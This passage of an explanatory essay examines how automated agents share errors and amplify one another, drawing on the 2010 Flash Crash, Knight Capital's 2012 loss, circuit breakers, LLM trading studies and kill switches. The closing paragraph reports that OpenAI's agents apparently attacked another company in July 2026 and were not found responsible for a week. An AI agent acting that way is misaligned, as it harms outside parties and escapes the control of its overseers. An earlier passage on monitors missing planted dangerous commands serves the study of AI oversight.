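share missed by all = c · m + (1 − c) · mⁿ

| Share of cases in which they decide alike | Fraud missed by three reviewers | Fraud missed by ten reviewers |
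|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

With an overlap of only 20%, three reviewers let through about 20 times as much fraud as independent ones would, and adding seven more hardly helps. The bank would do better to add a check that fails on different payments, such as a phone call to the customer.

People and software can also miss the same problems. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16.

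Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but more accurate models also tended to make similar errors even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys its investigating and reviewing agents from different companies will therefore probably reduce the overlap in their errors without removing it. The 60% figure can't be used as c because it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question.

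### One clue counted three times

Agents can also mislead one another without sharing a model. Suppose the bank's scoring agent detects that a customer has logged in from a new phone, which raises the odds of fraud from even to 4 to 1. It sends a warning to the investigating agent, which sends its own warning to an agent at the payee's bank. If that last agent treats the new phone and the two warnings as independent clues, each four times as common in fraud as in legitimate payments, it will put the odds at 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. That is above the 55-to-1 threshold in the earlier example, so the payee's bank rejects the payment, even though the only evidence is one new phone. The agents could avoid this by passing on the clue and its source instead of only a warning.

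Actions can build on one another in the same way. Suppose two agents keep responding to each other, and each response is 5% larger than the one before. After 100 such increases, the responses are about 131 times their original size. If each response takes a tenth of a second, that happens in ten seconds, well before an analyst could intervene. If each response were 5% smaller than the last, the responses would die out. Testing either agent alone might easily fail to show whether their responses to each other will grow or shrink.

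### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-measured cases come from financial markets, where exchanges record the time of every order. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed an afternoon when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

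Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 pm, buyers' standing orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since the early morning. At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which used some manual trading and software that took account of price, had taken the company more than five hours.

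High-frequency traders, whose software trades very rapidly and rarely holds much for long, were probably among the first buyers. From 2:41 they aggressively sold what they had bought. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini's price fell 1.7% over roughly the same period and more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

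Under the 9% rule, the program's own sales could make it sell faster. If each contract the fund sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, 9% of that trading would be more than one contract. The program would then sell faster every minute, even if nobody new wanted to buy. The rule was reasonable as long as high volume meant there were plenty of buyers, but it didn't mean that on that afternoon.

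At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard operates when a cascade of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at the time. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

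The five-second pause was too short for people to reconsider anything, and the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. If the pause helped, it did so by giving buy orders time to accumulate.

Individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Each pause was sensible on its own, but together they removed much of the demand while sell orders kept arriving. Some firms went back to manual trading and could handle the shares of only a few companies. A few shares traded for a penny, and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 pm levels.

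The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' separate pauses mostly removed buyers. If each of the bank's agents stops on its own when something looks odd, the rest of the system may likewise end up in a worse state than if everything had paused at once.

### What caused the crash

Researchers broadly agree on the sequence of events in the 2010 flash crash but not on how much each one mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept trading in the same pattern when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. If so, trading software can worsen a crash without malfunctioning.

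In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) emphasise the links between markets. When an asset has different prices in two markets, traders normally buy it where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which brings buyers from one market to another. Menkveld and Yueshen give what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, leaving a large seller dependent on the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash.

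In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he never meant to have filled. The CFTC's complaint, quoted by Nautilus, alleged that he had "directly contributed" to the 2010 flash crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed every order to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because his orders were too far from the current price to have much effect. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

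It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause caused the rebound. Preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) date the rebound from the pause, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery began almost immediately. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary too. Researchers cannot separate the effects of the pause and the late markings by studying a single crash.

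### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a botched software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped the function, but hadn't tested the function again. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, they switched on the old function, which kept sending new orders to the market. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers'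 orders were complete, but that information didn't reach the order-sending software. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made 4 million trades while processing 212 small orders.

The average cost of each minute without control was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

or about $170,000 per second. The loss may not have grown evenly, because it depended on the prices at which Knight could get out of its unwanted positions. At the average rate, though, a stop after one minute would have limited it to about $10 million, and five minutes spent discussing the problem cost about $51 million.

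Knight had warning of the problem an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 am, its system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up, but the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

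The limit on that account was $2 million. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At the average pace, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. But no software connected the limit to the order-sending system, so passing it had no effect.

Knight's staff made things worse when they intervened. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run the old function too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the orders kept going out, although they could have disconnected the system without a diagnosis. Knight later paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC (2013)).

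### Stopping the market

Regulators can also slow the environment in which automated systems act, rather than slowing each system. A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move. A price limit lets trading continue but forbids trades beyond a certain price.

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges began to halt trading in a large company's shares on every exchange for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes (The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*). They later replaced this rule with moving price limits backed by short halts. The new limits triggered nearly 1,300 halts in fewer than 500 shares and funds on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. Many of the halts hit funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggle to price such a fund when some of its shares aren't trading. Halting securities individually can therefore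 break the links between markets that Menkveld and Yueshen consider important.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes if a major share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening. The limits were close together, so investors who saw the first halt had reason to sell before the second closed the market. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. A halt can therefore cause some of the selling it is meant to stop, and it always delays people who need to trade for ordinary reasons.

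The five-second pause in Chicago avoided some of these problems because it was too short to trap anyone and covered the whole market for that contract. A bank could copy this by briefly holding all transfers to new payees when warnings surge, instead of letting each agent decide for itself. An hour-long hold, however, might lead worried customers to move their money through whatever channel was still open.

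### Speed bumps and batch auctions

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. This gives the exchange time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can exploit an old price.

The effect of a speed bump on a market seems to depend on which traders it delays. Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, found that market quality improved after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. But in *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) studied a Canadian speed bump that some fast traders could avoid, and found that it helped those traders while making the market as a whole worse.

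A speed bump this short does almost nothing to help humans supervise. It would slow an agent that responds in a tenth of a second by about 0.35%. The fund's selling program in 2010 operated minute by minute, so the delay would barely have affected it.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a larger change, in which exchanges would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at one price. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, even by a millionth of a second. Under the proposal, slightly slower traders could still compete on price.

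Their evidence comes partly from the E-mini and the fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour but hardly at all over a millisecond, so the fastest trader can profit from the difference. As trading got faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per opportunity stayed about the same, so traders still had a reason to compete on speed.

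This is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't test batching as a solution. Taiwan's stock exchange batched orders into auctions every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020. Batching also makes everyone wait, and an exchange that adopts it alone may lose business to rivals that trade continuously.

An auction every tenth of a second would also not give a supervisor time to act. The two agents in the earlier example, which overreact by 5%, could still complete 100 rounds in ten seconds. Longer intervals could help with less urgent decisions. If the bank released transfers to new payees once an hour, an analyst could see a raised limit, a new payee and a large payment together before the money moved. Customers would wait half an hour on average, which might be fine for someone paying a new builder but not for someone stranded without a hotel room.

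### Trading agents that use language models

Most tests of AI trading agents can't show how the agents would affect one another. In a test that replays past prices, no other agents react, and the agent's own orders don't move the price. In Xia and colleagues' survey, researchers had tested 80 of the systems by letting them make trading decisions, and only 47 of those had explicit trading costs. Xia and colleagues list market impact, latency and cascades of made-up information among the unsolved problems.

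Simulated markets are more informative. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had language models trade with one another using assigned strategies. The markets produced both bubbles and sensible prices, and the models generally followed their instructions whether or not doing so made money. Lopez-Lira warns that models given similar prompts may respond alike and destabilise a market. A thousand investors using the same assistant could then act like a single very large investor, such as Waddell & Reed during its 20 minutes of selling.

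By contrast, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a laboratory experiment in which people can follow either their own information or the crowd, and found that language models relied more on their own information than people had. But the models did follow the crowd when told to maximise profit in settings where doing so was profitable. Independent judgement also protects a market only if the agents have different information. Agents that use the same model and read the same false news report can all make the same trade without copying one another.

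### Who can stop the agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The International Monetary Fund recommended in 2024 that authorities and exchanges review their circuit breakers with AI trading in mind.

Existing rules require some means of stopping automated trading. In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill switch that cancels all their unexecuted orders at once. Their monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000, and the losses would have continued until someone acted on the alert. The American rule that Knight broke requires controls that block orders beyond set financial limits before they reach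 the market, without anyone having to read an e-mail.

A kill switch can only stop actions that haven't happened yet. Knight could have cancelled its remaining orders and still owned billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want. If many firms used their kill switches at once, they could repeat the second half of the Flash Crash, when sellers kept arriving after the buyers had gone. Firms and exchanges would have to agree in advance who stops, in what sequence, and which orders stay in place.

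To stop agents, people also have to know that something is wrong. In July 2026, about a week after its agents' attack on another company ended, OpenAI discovered that they were probably responsible. Hard limits on what agents can reach and how much they can do apply even when no one has noticed a problem.
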